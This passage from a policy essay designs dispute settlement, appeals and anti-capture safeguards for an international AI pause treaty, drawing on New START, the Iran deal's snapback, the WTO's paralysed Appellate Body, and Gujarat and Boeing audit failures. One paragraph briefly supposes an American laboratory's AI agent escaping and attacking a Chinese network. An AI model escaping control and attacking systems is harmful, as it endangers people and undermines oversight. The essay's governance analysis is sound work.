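The two governments agreed to stop inspections and commission meetings during the COVID-19 pandemic. NTI, an American non-proliferation group, says the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022 and Russia refused. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) also cites unsatisfactory implementation of parts of the treaty. Washington responded to the suspension by withholding its own data.

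Russia promised to stay within the limits, but nobody could check this as they had before. By January 2025 the State Department could say only that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Because of a war unrelated to the treaty's limits, the department had to estimate a number that inspectors used to check. A crisis over Taiwan could disrupt an AI commission's checks in the same way. The AI agreement should state how long a party may withhold data before its rival can suspend a matching duty, and allow each side to suspend one duty at a time.

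New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding cap on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump called it a bad deal that was being "grossly violated", Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026) reported. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and the two were not talking. In September, the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

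Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains that China is reluctant to join nuclear talks partly because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It may similarly object to an AI pause, since a pause could keep it in second place. China has never had a commission like these with the United States. American and Soviet officials had handled minor complaints for years before the Krasnoyarsk dispute, but an AI commission might have to start with a serious one.

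### How the Iran deal turned the veto round

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also had no independent judge of breaches, but it avoided the endless talking. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, and in return the UN Security Council lifted sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, with the European Union as a participant and coordinator. The nuclear agency supplied the facts. If one party thought that another was breaking the deal, the dispute moved through fixed steps:

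| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Joint Commission, in which all the parties sat, tried to resolve the complaint | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers considered it, or an advisory board of three gave a non-binding opinion, or both at once | 15 days |
| The Joint Commission considered the board's opinion | 5 days |
| If still dissatisfied, the complaining party could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance" | No deadline |
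| The Security Council had to pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted | 30 days |
| Without such a resolution, the old sanctions returned automatically | At the end of the 30 days |

The parties could extend the first two steps by consensus. The advisory board would have one member named by each side in the dispute and a third, independent member, though the deal did not say who would choose the third member.

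The last two steps are known as snapback. New UN sanctions normally need nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. Under the deal, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted had to meet those same requirements, so Britain, France or the United States could veto it and bring the sanctions back even if Russia and China objected. The red-light vote on chemical weapons inspections similarly lets an inspection go ahead unless its opponents gather enough votes to stop it.

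The deal also had a faster process for settling disputes about access to undeclared sites. If Iran and the nuclear agency could not agree within 14 days, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. The votes of five of the eight members were enough for a decision, so Iran, Russia and China could not block one together. But when the United States left the deal in 2018, only four Western votes remained, one too few. An AI commission of two countries would have no majority when they disagreed, and Washington and Beijing would each suspect that any members added to break ties favoured the other.

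### Snapback in 2025

The first attempt to use snapback failed. In August 2020 the United States claimed it could still trigger the procedure, although it had left the deal two years earlier. Thirteen of the Council's other 14 members objected, and almost nobody treated the sanctions as restored.

Britain, France and Germany had a better claim because they had stayed in the deal. They had opened a dispute in the Joint Commission in January 2020, and by 2025 Iran was enriching uranium far beyond the agreed limits. They notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, 30 days after the notification.

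Iran, Russia and China called the step void. They argued that the Europeans had not completed the earlier stages and had broken the deal themselves, partly by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in 2023. The Europeans replied that they had spent more than five years trying to settle the dispute they opened in 2020, and that Iran's violations were far more serious. On 18 October, when the original resolution was due to expire, Iran, Russia and China declared that both the resolution and its snapback procedure had ended.

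The Europeans had the stronger case, since they were still parties and Iran's enrichment was not in doubt. But the objection about the earlier stages had some basis, and the deal gave nobody the authority to decide whether a complainant had completed them. Snapback therefore overcame the veto in the Council but did not ensure that Russia and China would enforce the result. It also left the Europeans little choice of timing. To get the full 30 days before the resolution expired, they had to give notice by 18 September, even if talks looked promising.

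Washington and Beijing could not simply copy the UN procedure, because they would first have to approve sanctions against themselves. They could instead make their own concessions conditional. For example, the United States could relax some controls on chip exports, and China could do the same for rare earths, which chipmakers need. Either side could then give notice of a breach, and its own concession would lapse after 30 days unless it withdrew the complaint. This would need no outside enforcer, but it would let either side end the bargain on a pretext. The complainant should therefore at least have to publish its evidence and let a three-member board comment before the 30 days run out. The treaty should name someone to appoint the third member if the two governments cannot agree.

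### The US-China channel

The American and Chinese governments have begun much more simply, with talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that their officials held the first AI dialogue under the current arrangements just before Xi visited Washington in September 2026. After the summit, both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

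*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in one term. The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi had agreed on the new name. The mismatch is harmless in a press release, but in a treaty it could let each government claim that a particular system fell outside the rules.

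An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American laboratory's agent escaped and attacked a Chinese network, the Chinese government would need to know quickly whether the attack was an accident or an act of war. The United States and the Soviet Union set an encouraging precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents. The Standing Consultative Commission, created the next year, took over that agreement and later worked out faster ways to send the warnings.

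A communication channel works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Routine test messages and reports of small incidents would help build that habit.

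The Shenzhen talks added little that a commission could use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government included this in its written statements after the talks or has explained how it would work. The agreement would be very hard to verify anyway, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation within two seconds is still involved in the decision, and satellites cannot show how long he considered it.

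*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open. Access to chips might give Beijing a reason to accept checks, just as the prospect of a new arms treaty gave Moscow a reason to give up its radar. But a quarrel over chips could also shut down the AI dialogue, much as the war in Ukraine shut down New START's inspections.

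So far the two countries have announced no limits on AI development, so neither has any to breach. They have published no definition of an incident, no duty to report one and no deadline for answering a question. Nor have they agreed to exchange data about laboratories or chips. Finke expects that great powers in an AI agreement would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, a government has little reason to comply when its rival has no evidence of a breach that others would believe.

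The two governments could do some of this without a pause treaty. They could promise to report listed incidents to each other within 24 hours, much as governments report outbreaks to WHO. They could name permanent technical representatives, who would meet on fixed dates even when relations were bad. They could also practise on a harmless case, with each side testing the same public model and comparing results. If American and Chinese experts could not agree on what that model can do, they would probably not agree about a secret one.

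## Whether rulings should be binding and open to appeal

The United States and China have let outsiders judge their trade, though never their nuclear arsenals. The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, hears complaints that a member's tariffs, subsidies or regulations break the trade agreements. Comerma (2026), in *Litigating Rivalry*, counts 165 complaints against the United States and 53 against China by September 2025. The United States filed nearly half of those against China. For almost 25 years, a government that lost a case could appeal but could not veto the final ruling. Since December 2019, a losing government has in effect been able to veto a ruling by appealing it, because the United States has kept the appeal court from sitting.

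### How the WTO removed the loser's veto

Under the trade system before 1995, a ruling took effect only if every member agreed, so the losing member could block it. *Informing WTO Reform* (Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste, 2020) recounts that losers often did so in the system's last years, frequently in cases the United States had won. The United States retaliated on its own authority, and in the negotiations that created the WTO it pressed for strict deadlines and an end to blocking.

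The negotiators reversed the rule in the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), under which members adopt a ruling unless every one of them, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The same rule applies to opening a case. When Brazil asked on 24 November 2026 for a ruling on new American tariffs, the United States objected, but it can delay the case only until the next meeting at which Brazil asks again.

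A World Trade Organization dispute starts with up to 60 days of talks. Three panelists chosen for the case then establish the facts and decide whether the defendant broke the rules. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. Its seven members serve four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them hear each appeal. They have 60 days to rule, which can be extended to 90 at most. If the loser does not comply within a reasonable period, the winner can retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, up to the value of its own losses.

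Governments used the system heavily. They had brought 618 disputes by September 2023, according to Van den Bossche (2023), in *Can the WTO Dispute Settlement System Be Revived?*, and panels and the Appellate Body had issued 438 reports. The International Court of Justice delivered 90 judgments in the same period. But the WTO was slow, as the averages in Hoekman and colleagues' data show:

| Stage | Time allowed | Average |
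|---|---|---|
| Talks | 2 months | 5.4 months |
| Panel | 9 months | 17.1 months |
| Appeal | 2 to 3 months | 4.3 months |
| Period to comply, if an arbitrator sets it | 15 months as a guideline | 11.5 months |
| Second panel, if the sides dispute compliance | 3 months | 13.2 months |

The first four averages add up to more than three years, although they come from different sets of cases. At the pace METR reported, AI time horizons would more than double during the appeal alone.

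Van den Bossche, a former chair of the WTO's Appellate Body, calls the record of compliance "excellent" but gives no rate. Noncompliance can last for decades. The European Union took about 20 years to change its unlawful rules on banana imports, and Ecuador never received compensation for the trade it lost. In April 2026, the United States was still reporting on a 2001 ruling about Japanese steel and said it would confer with Congress, according to the USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO* (2026).

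Hoekman and colleagues point out that a government willing to put up with retaliation can in practice avoid complying with a ruling. That may be tolerable in a trade dispute over bananas, but in an AI pause, a rich laboratory could accept the penalty and finish a dangerous model. A binding ruling on AI should therefore require the work to stop, with penalties that keep rising until it does.

### How one member emptied the court

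The negotiators removed the veto over rulings but left one over the appointment of judges. The Understanding requires vacancies on the Appellate Body to be filled "as they arise", but members make the appointments by consensus. With seven evenly staggered four-year terms, a seat falls vacant about every seven months. A single government that blocks every appointment can therefore reduce the Appellate Body to fewer than the three members it needs in less than three years.

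The United States did roughly that. In 2016 the Obama administration refused to reappoint Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, because of rulings he had taken part in. The Trump administration began blocking all appointments the next year. By 11 December 2019 the court had only one member left, whose term ended in November 2020.

The main American complaint is that the Appellate Body invented obligations that Congress never approved, particularly limits on tariffs against dumped or subsidised goods. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* notes that other members shared some of these concerns. Defenders blamed vague treaty text. A court has to decide a case even when the text is unclear, and WTO members could almost never agree on new wording to correct it. Kucik's *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva* found that the United States lost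 89% of its disputes, against an average of 92% for all members. This is some evidence against an anti-American bias, but the court could still have invented obligations for all members.

The complaints about procedure were stronger. The Appellate Body often took more than 90 days without the parties' consent, and it let members finish cases after their terms had ended. Disputes had grown, and the WTO Appellate Body's *Appellate Body 2013 Workload Paper* (2013) reported that the panel rulings under appeal had more than doubled in average length, to about 364 pages. Panels also overran by far more than the Appellate Body did, which American officials did not stress. But the Understanding sets 90 days as an absolute limit, and judges who ignore an explicit deadline give their opponents an argument against them regardless of who won.

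In October 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, proposed a compromise. Appeals could exceed 90 days only if the parties agreed, departing judges could finish only cases they had already heard, and rulings would not create precedent. The United States rejected it, saying that members had not discussed why the court felt free to exceed its mandate. Van den Bossche suspects that the United States wanted to use its economic power without restraint, especially against China. He was a judge on the court until 2019 and is hardly neutral, but his suspicion is more plausible because the United States rejected terms that met most of the procedural complaints.

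### Appeals that nobody can hear

The empty court would have done much less damage if members could adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. The rules forbid this, so a losing party can now block a ruling indefinitely by appealing to a court that cannot sit, which lawyers call "appealing into the void". Van den Bossche counted 20 such appeals from the 29 panel reports issued between December 2019 and September 2023. The total had reached 32 by April 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*.

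The United States has itself appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which it keeps from functioning by blocking appointments. In February 2026 it appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, in a case brought by China, and at the same meeting it blocked new appointments for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). By 24 November it had blocked them 102 times, and 132 members were asking for the vacancies to be filled (WTO, 2026, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*).

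Governments still bring WTO cases, though fewer than before. New disputes fell from 39 in 2018 to five in 2020 and rose to 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). Comerma sees litigation partly as bargaining leverage, which would explain why a government might want a ruling that its opponent can block. Advisory rulings from an AI body might also provide leverage. But each side in a pause stops on the understanding that the other must stop too, and an advisory ruling cannot give it that assurance.

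In April 2020, nineteen WTO members, including the European Union and China, began the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) to restore appeals in disputes among themselves. They promise to take appeals to three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, whose award is final. Because the promise is only political, the two sides in each dispute also sign a binding agreement within 60 days of the panel's creation, before either knows who will lose. By June 2025 the arrangement covered 57 WTO members and 57.6% of world trade, according to the European Commission's *Multilateral trading order strengthened as UK joins interim appeals system* (2025).

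Members have rarely needed the arrangement. The first arbitrators took 74 days to rule on Colombia's duties on frozen fries in December 2022, though Van den Bossche cautions that the appeal was small and simple. The second award, which the law firm Aceris Law describes, concerned China's enforcement of intellectual property rights. China has therefore accepted a final ruling by outsiders that it could have avoided by staying out of the arrangement. The United States has stayed out, and an AI pause could not work around its absence in the same way.

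### Keeping the appeal panel alive

The WTO already had a better appointment rule for its panels. If the two sides can't agree on panelists within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to choose them. Hoekman and colleagues found that the Director-General makes about 70% of these appointments, and no government can prevent a panel from being filled. An AI treaty could borrow this rule for its appeal panel. If a seat stayed empty for 60 days, an official named in the treaty would fill it by lot from a long list that the parties had approved when they signed.

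Judges should also stay until their successors arrive, and should finish the cases they have heard. The treaty has to provide for this, because the Appellate Body relied on its own working rules and the United States objected. Staying on would tempt a government to block the successor of a judge it liked, but selection by lot would prevent that. Limiting judges to a single term would prevent a government from threatening a judge's reappointment, as the Obama administration did.

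The parties still have to choose whether an order stays in force during an appeal. If an appeal suspends the order, the halted laboratory's government benefits when the appeal panel cannot sit, because the suspension continues. If the order stays in force, the laboratory's rivals benefit instead, because nobody can overturn it. Either rule therefore gives someone a reason to keep the panel's seats vacant. The parties cannot safely choose between the two rules until the appointment rule prevents this.

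Even a well-protected panel may lose a powerful member's consent. American officials describe the limits on WTO rulings as vital to US sovereignty, and they would probably say the same about limits on AI rulings. One concession would be to let the parties overrule the panel's reading of the treaty for future cases, perhaps by a two-thirds vote. A government that disliked a precedent could then seek a vote instead of attacking the panel. The vote should not reopen the case already decided, because every losing government would then try to gather enough votes to overturn the ruling against it.

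### Remedies for a laboratory wrongly halted

The case for some remedy is very strong because a cautious body will often be wrong. In the earlier example, 95 of the 140 models that failed the test were harmless. An unjustified pause wastes money, and if the order stops only one laboratory, its rivals may take its customers and staff. Without a way to correct mistakes, governments may refuse to sign or may start ignoring the orders.

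If an appeal suspends the order, the ruling would often come too late to prevent the harm. Even if the appeal took only 74 days, as in the frozen fries case, a laboratory with about 39,000 of the chips in the earlier example could finish a forbidden training run of 10²⁶ operations before the ruling. OpenAI's two-week training pause in 2026 would have ended long before a 74-day appeal did.

| Remedy | Is the work stopped meanwhile? | Benefit to a laboratory wrongly halted | Main weakness |
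|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal that suspends the order | No | It can carry on at once | It may finish the dangerous work first |
| Appeal with the order in force | Yes | It can resume if it wins | It loses weeks |
| Review after the order ends | Yes | A public correction | It cannot recover the lost time |
| Compensation | Yes | Money | Somebody has to pay |
| Order that expires unless renewed | Yes, until it expires | It can resume without suing | A justified order may lapse |

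The most likely error in a trigger ruling is a false alarm, and an appeal limited to points of law, like the WTO's, would not catch it. The independent second test suggested earlier would clear about 86 of the 95 harmless models, and it could take days rather than the months an appeal takes. It would also clear four or five of the 45 dangerous models, so when the two results differ, the body should look closely at why.

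A breach ruling should be open to a proper appeal, because a false accusation does more damage than a false alarm. The order should stay in force during the appeal, which should be decided within perhaps 30 days. The appeal panel could let some work resume earlier under supervision if the laboratory had a strong case and the work could not produce a more capable model. Appeals should cover the facts as well as the law, since the accused will usually deny the facts.

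Review after the fact is too weak to be the only remedy, but it would discipline the body. Every order should be reviewed, including those that ended before anyone could appeal. Reviewers should ask whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. If they treated every unnecessary pause as misconduct, the body's officials would soon act only when they were certain.

Compensation would make early orders easier to accept. Under WTO rules it is voluntary and in practice does not cover past losses, so an AI treaty would need its own scheme. A 14-day hold that idled 100,000 chips, each worth $3 an hour, would cost about $100 million, roughly what the OPCW spends in a year. The body could not pay that from its own budget, and having to pay would make its officials hesitate to stop anyone. A levy on all frontier laboratories could fund the compensation instead. Compensation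 should cover the cost of idle chips and staff but not lost profits, which nobody could estimate fairly, and a laboratory that had withheld required data should get nothing.

Expiry protects a laboratory even when the appeal panel fails. Shorter terms end mistaken orders sooner, but they also make justified orders more likely to lapse. Suppose each renewal has a 50% chance of ending a mistaken order. The order would then last two months on average with monthly renewals and six months with quarterly ones. If each renewal of a justified order has a 10% chance of failing, perhaps because members tire of it or a laboratory lobbies well, the chance that the order is still in force after six months is 53% with monthly renewals and 81% with quarterly ones.

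The evidence is weakest at the start, so the first order should be short and later ones longer. The 14-day hold could lead to a three-month pause, renewable after a fresh technical assessment. If renewal needed a majority of the council, a halted laboratory's allies could end the pause by abstaining. The parties could instead follow the snapback model and renew the pause automatically when the assessment finds that the danger remains, unless three quarters of the council vote to end it. A pause should lapse if no assessment arrives on time, unless the laboratory has obstructed the assessment, so that officials cannot prolong a pause by doing nothing.

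## Keeping the laboratories from capturing the body

Rules on votes, deadlines and appeals work only if the people applying them want the right answer. A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. In his classic 1971 account, the economist George Stigler traced capture to an imbalance in what people stand to gain. Suppose a 14-day hold costs a laboratory $100 million and makes a billion people safer, which is worth 20 cents to each of them. The benefits total $200 million, twice the cost, but the laboratory has good reason to spend millions fighting the hold, while nobody else has enough at stake to write a letter supporting it.

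Capture seldom requires a bribe. An evaluator who hopes for another contract, or for a job, can give the laboratory the benefit of every doubt, perhaps without noticing. Laboratories could gain this kind of influence over an AI body through five channels:

| Channel | How it could distort a ruling | Main remedy | Evidence that the remedy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | The laboratory hires whoever asks the least | Random assignment | Good, but from pollution audits and only as part of a package |
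| Money | The evaluator or the body needs the laboratory's fees | Fixed pay from a common fund | The same experiment |
| Data and tools | The body knows only what the laboratory passes on | Its own tests and computers, and a duty to disclose | Limited; aviation shows the harm more clearly than the cure |
| Hiring in both directions | Staff favour a past or future employer | Recusal, sale of shares, paid cooling-off periods | Mostly reasoning |
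| Home governments | A government threatens the budget or the director | A protected term and a financial reserve | A tribunal backed the principle, too late to save the director |

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to choose and pay evaluators comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996 the state required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had respectable safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping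 measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment they ran with the board in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
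- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' fees depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air. The colleges' measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

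Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones, where a plant could no longer choose, pay or drop them. So the old system did not fail simply because it had attracted dishonest people.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings vary between plants. It fell mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The exact figure is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group affect it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

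The plants seem to have responded to the likely punishment. The board threatened closure or ordered the power cut in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An AI body should expect laboratories to respond in the same way, so honest evaluations will change their conduct only where a bad result is likely to stop their work.

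The experiment could not show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Rating and assigning AI evaluators

Anthropic has proposed borrowing part of this design. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most generous evaluator. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, and that highly rated ones could then be assigned to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

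| Feature | Gujarat experiment | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The researchers, at random | The developer, unless the government adopts random assignment |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Government money or a common industry fund, as options |
| Repeat checks | A fifth of readings, unannounced | None required |
| Reward for accuracy | A bonus in the second year | A rating, based on criteria such as the rigour of public reasoning |

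The proposal, which notably came from a laboratory, is better than letting laboratories hire whichever evaluators they like. But it leaves out the repeat checks, which may have kept the Gujarat auditors honest, and it treats random assignment and pooled pay as options for governments. A rating based on public reasoning might also reward evaluators who write well over those who find the most problems.

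Even the full Gujarat package would need changes, because there are so few AI laboratories. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's blueprint for regulation, counts roughly five. In Gujarat, a team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each audit had a 20% chance of a repeat check, a team that falsified all 15 would have about a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) of avoiding every check. At the same rate, an AI evaluator who reviewed one laboratory's risk report every six months would have a 64% chance of avoiding checks for a whole year. An AI body should therefore repeat part of every evaluation.

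Random assignment also protects less when the pool is small. Suppose only four organisations are qualified and two are lenient. A laboratory that can choose will always get a lenient one, while random assignment cuts the chance to one in two. If the body assigns two evaluators who work separately, the chance that both are lenient falls to one in six. The laboratory can still try to befriend all four, since it will meet each again soon.

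A bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure the true risk of an AI model, whereas the colleges could measure the same chimney again. The bonus for accuracy would therefore have to be based on cases with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI body could do this with unannounced runs of the hidden-capability tests suggested earlier.

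Evaluators need time to learn a laboratory's systems, so a new lottery every few months would waste much of their work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's books. If each laboratory had two evaluators on two-year terms, the body could replace one each year. The newcomer would learn from the remaining evaluator and might notice if that evaluator had become too lenient with the laboratory.

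Khan questions whether a market of private evaluators is needed. Such markets make sense when a government has too many assessments to handle itself, but there are only about five laboratories. For a treaty body, the equivalent would be to have the secretariat's own staff do the evaluations, so that laboratories could not choose their evaluators. I think this is the better arrangement, provided that outsiders repeat some of the work. Otherwise a laboratory or a government could sway the results by influencing a single employer.

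### Paying for the body

A common fund breaks the link between one laboratory's fee and one evaluator's verdict. The fund need not be very large. Dave Karpf, a critic of industry self-regulation, reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that rate, 100 evaluators would cost $40 million. Anthropic's framework would cover companies that train models above a compute threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If five laboratories each spent only $1 billion on research, a 1% levy on that spending would raise $50 million.

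A levy on the laboratories' current spending would give the body a financial reason to avoid pauses, since its income would fall whenever they cut back. The parties should fix each laboratory's payment several years ahead and collect it through its government. A laboratory under investigation could not then withhold its share or offer to pay extra.

Laboratories can also benefit if the body lacks the money to do its job. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when the agency was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. In a treaty, laboratories should have to wait during an extension,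 and the levy should rise automatically if the body keeps needing extensions because it is short of staff.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

Gujarat's regulator learned little from the old audits, but it could at least send its own inspectors to a plant. A regulator of complex technology may depend on the company even to understand what it is inspecting. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, and in 2005 it restructured the system to give manufacturers more authority. Some Boeing engineers, known as authorised representatives, checked on the FAA's behalf that Boeing's designs met the agency's rules, while remaining Boeing employees.

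How this worked is directly relevant to AI policy because Amodei holds up the FAA as a model for AI oversight, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane's new software, MCAS, could automatically push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

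The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists several warnings that never reached the regulator or the pilots:

- In 2013 an authorised representative agreed with a Boeing plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and about faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Both problems contributed to the crashes.
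- A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes four seconds. Boeing did not share the result, and no rule required it to.

Boeing also never classified MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have drawn more of the FAA's attention. The company could therefore influence what the regulator looked at as well as what it found. A laboratory would have the same power if it could decide which training runs counted as frontier work.

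The committee blamed the FAA's weak oversight on "regulatory capture". Its Democratic staff wrote the document, but some of the evidence came from inside the agency. In a draft staff survey, 43% of respondents in the aviation safety branch thought the FAA delegated too much. Among those who certify aircraft, 56% thought outsiders had too much influence and that this was affecting safety. Several career officials also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's experts and sided with Boeing.

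The transportation department's inspector general put more weight on gaps in the process. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedure, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. These accounts are compatible, because a regulator can follow every rule and still be captured if the rules let the company decide what the regulator is told.

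The FAA had already tried a mild remedy, a settlement that took effect in January 2016 and barred the two most senior people in Boeing's delegated unit from advocating for Boeing. The 2016 concerns about MCAS still did not reach the FAA. After the crashes, Congress went further with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA the power to approve members of delegated units, and banned bonuses to FAA staff for meeting certification deadlines.

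The new law did not solve the problem at once. In February 2021 the committee's chair was still pressing the FAA to implement it "without delay" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021). Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the inspector general thought "much work remains". Three years later, an expert panel set up by the law found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities to retaliate against its representatives, but could still do so through their salaries and layoff rankings.

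An AI body will need some help from laboratory staff, who know the systems best. It should let them run only checks that its own staff can repeat, and never the test that decides whether a trigger has occurred. Anyone who does such work should report directly to the body, and the laboratory should need the body's consent to dismiss them or cut their pay. The treaty should also require laboratories to hand over unfavourable results even if nobody has asked for them.

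The body can also depend on the laboratories, less obviously, for its tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have the government's testing centre work with the laboratories, using data they supply, to develop ways to measure how much AI accelerates AI research. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, and recommends published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the public body. The blueprint also expects assessors to use AI. If the body does, it should run the models on its own computers and compare results from rival laboratories' models, in case one model's assessments favour its maker. This is affordable because running a test takes far less computing power than training a model.

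### Pay, shares and the next job

Few people outside the frontier laboratories have worked on frontier models, so an AI body will have to hire from the laboratories and will lose staff to them. Khan considers a revolving door "close to unavoidable" for any credible evaluator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that outside evaluators who sat beside Anthropic's employees and did similar work for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for jobs there. If funders deeply invested in Anthropic matched the employees' pay, Karpf would still doubt the evaluators' independence. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts the firm approved before its collapse in 2001.

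Karpf is right about the incentive, but a public levy would let the body pay well without taking money from the laboratories' investors. The body could not match the top offers, which for some engineers are now worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. It would have to rely partly on people who care about the work, as many public institutions do. It could also make leaving less tempting by offering long contracts and time for research.

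Shares may distort judgement more than salaries do. Suppose an evaluator holds $2 million of stock in a former employer, and a pause would cut the share price by 10%. Voting for the pause would cost the evaluator $200,000, or half a year's pay at the rate above. Stock in a rival creates the opposite bias. Anthropic proposes that evaluators disclose their shareholdings, but disclosure leaves the incentive in place. Staff and panel members should have to sell their shares, without a tax penalty. The US government already lets officials postpone capital gains tax when ethics rules force them to sell an asset. If the shares are hard to sell, the holder should at least stay out of cases involving that company or its competitors.

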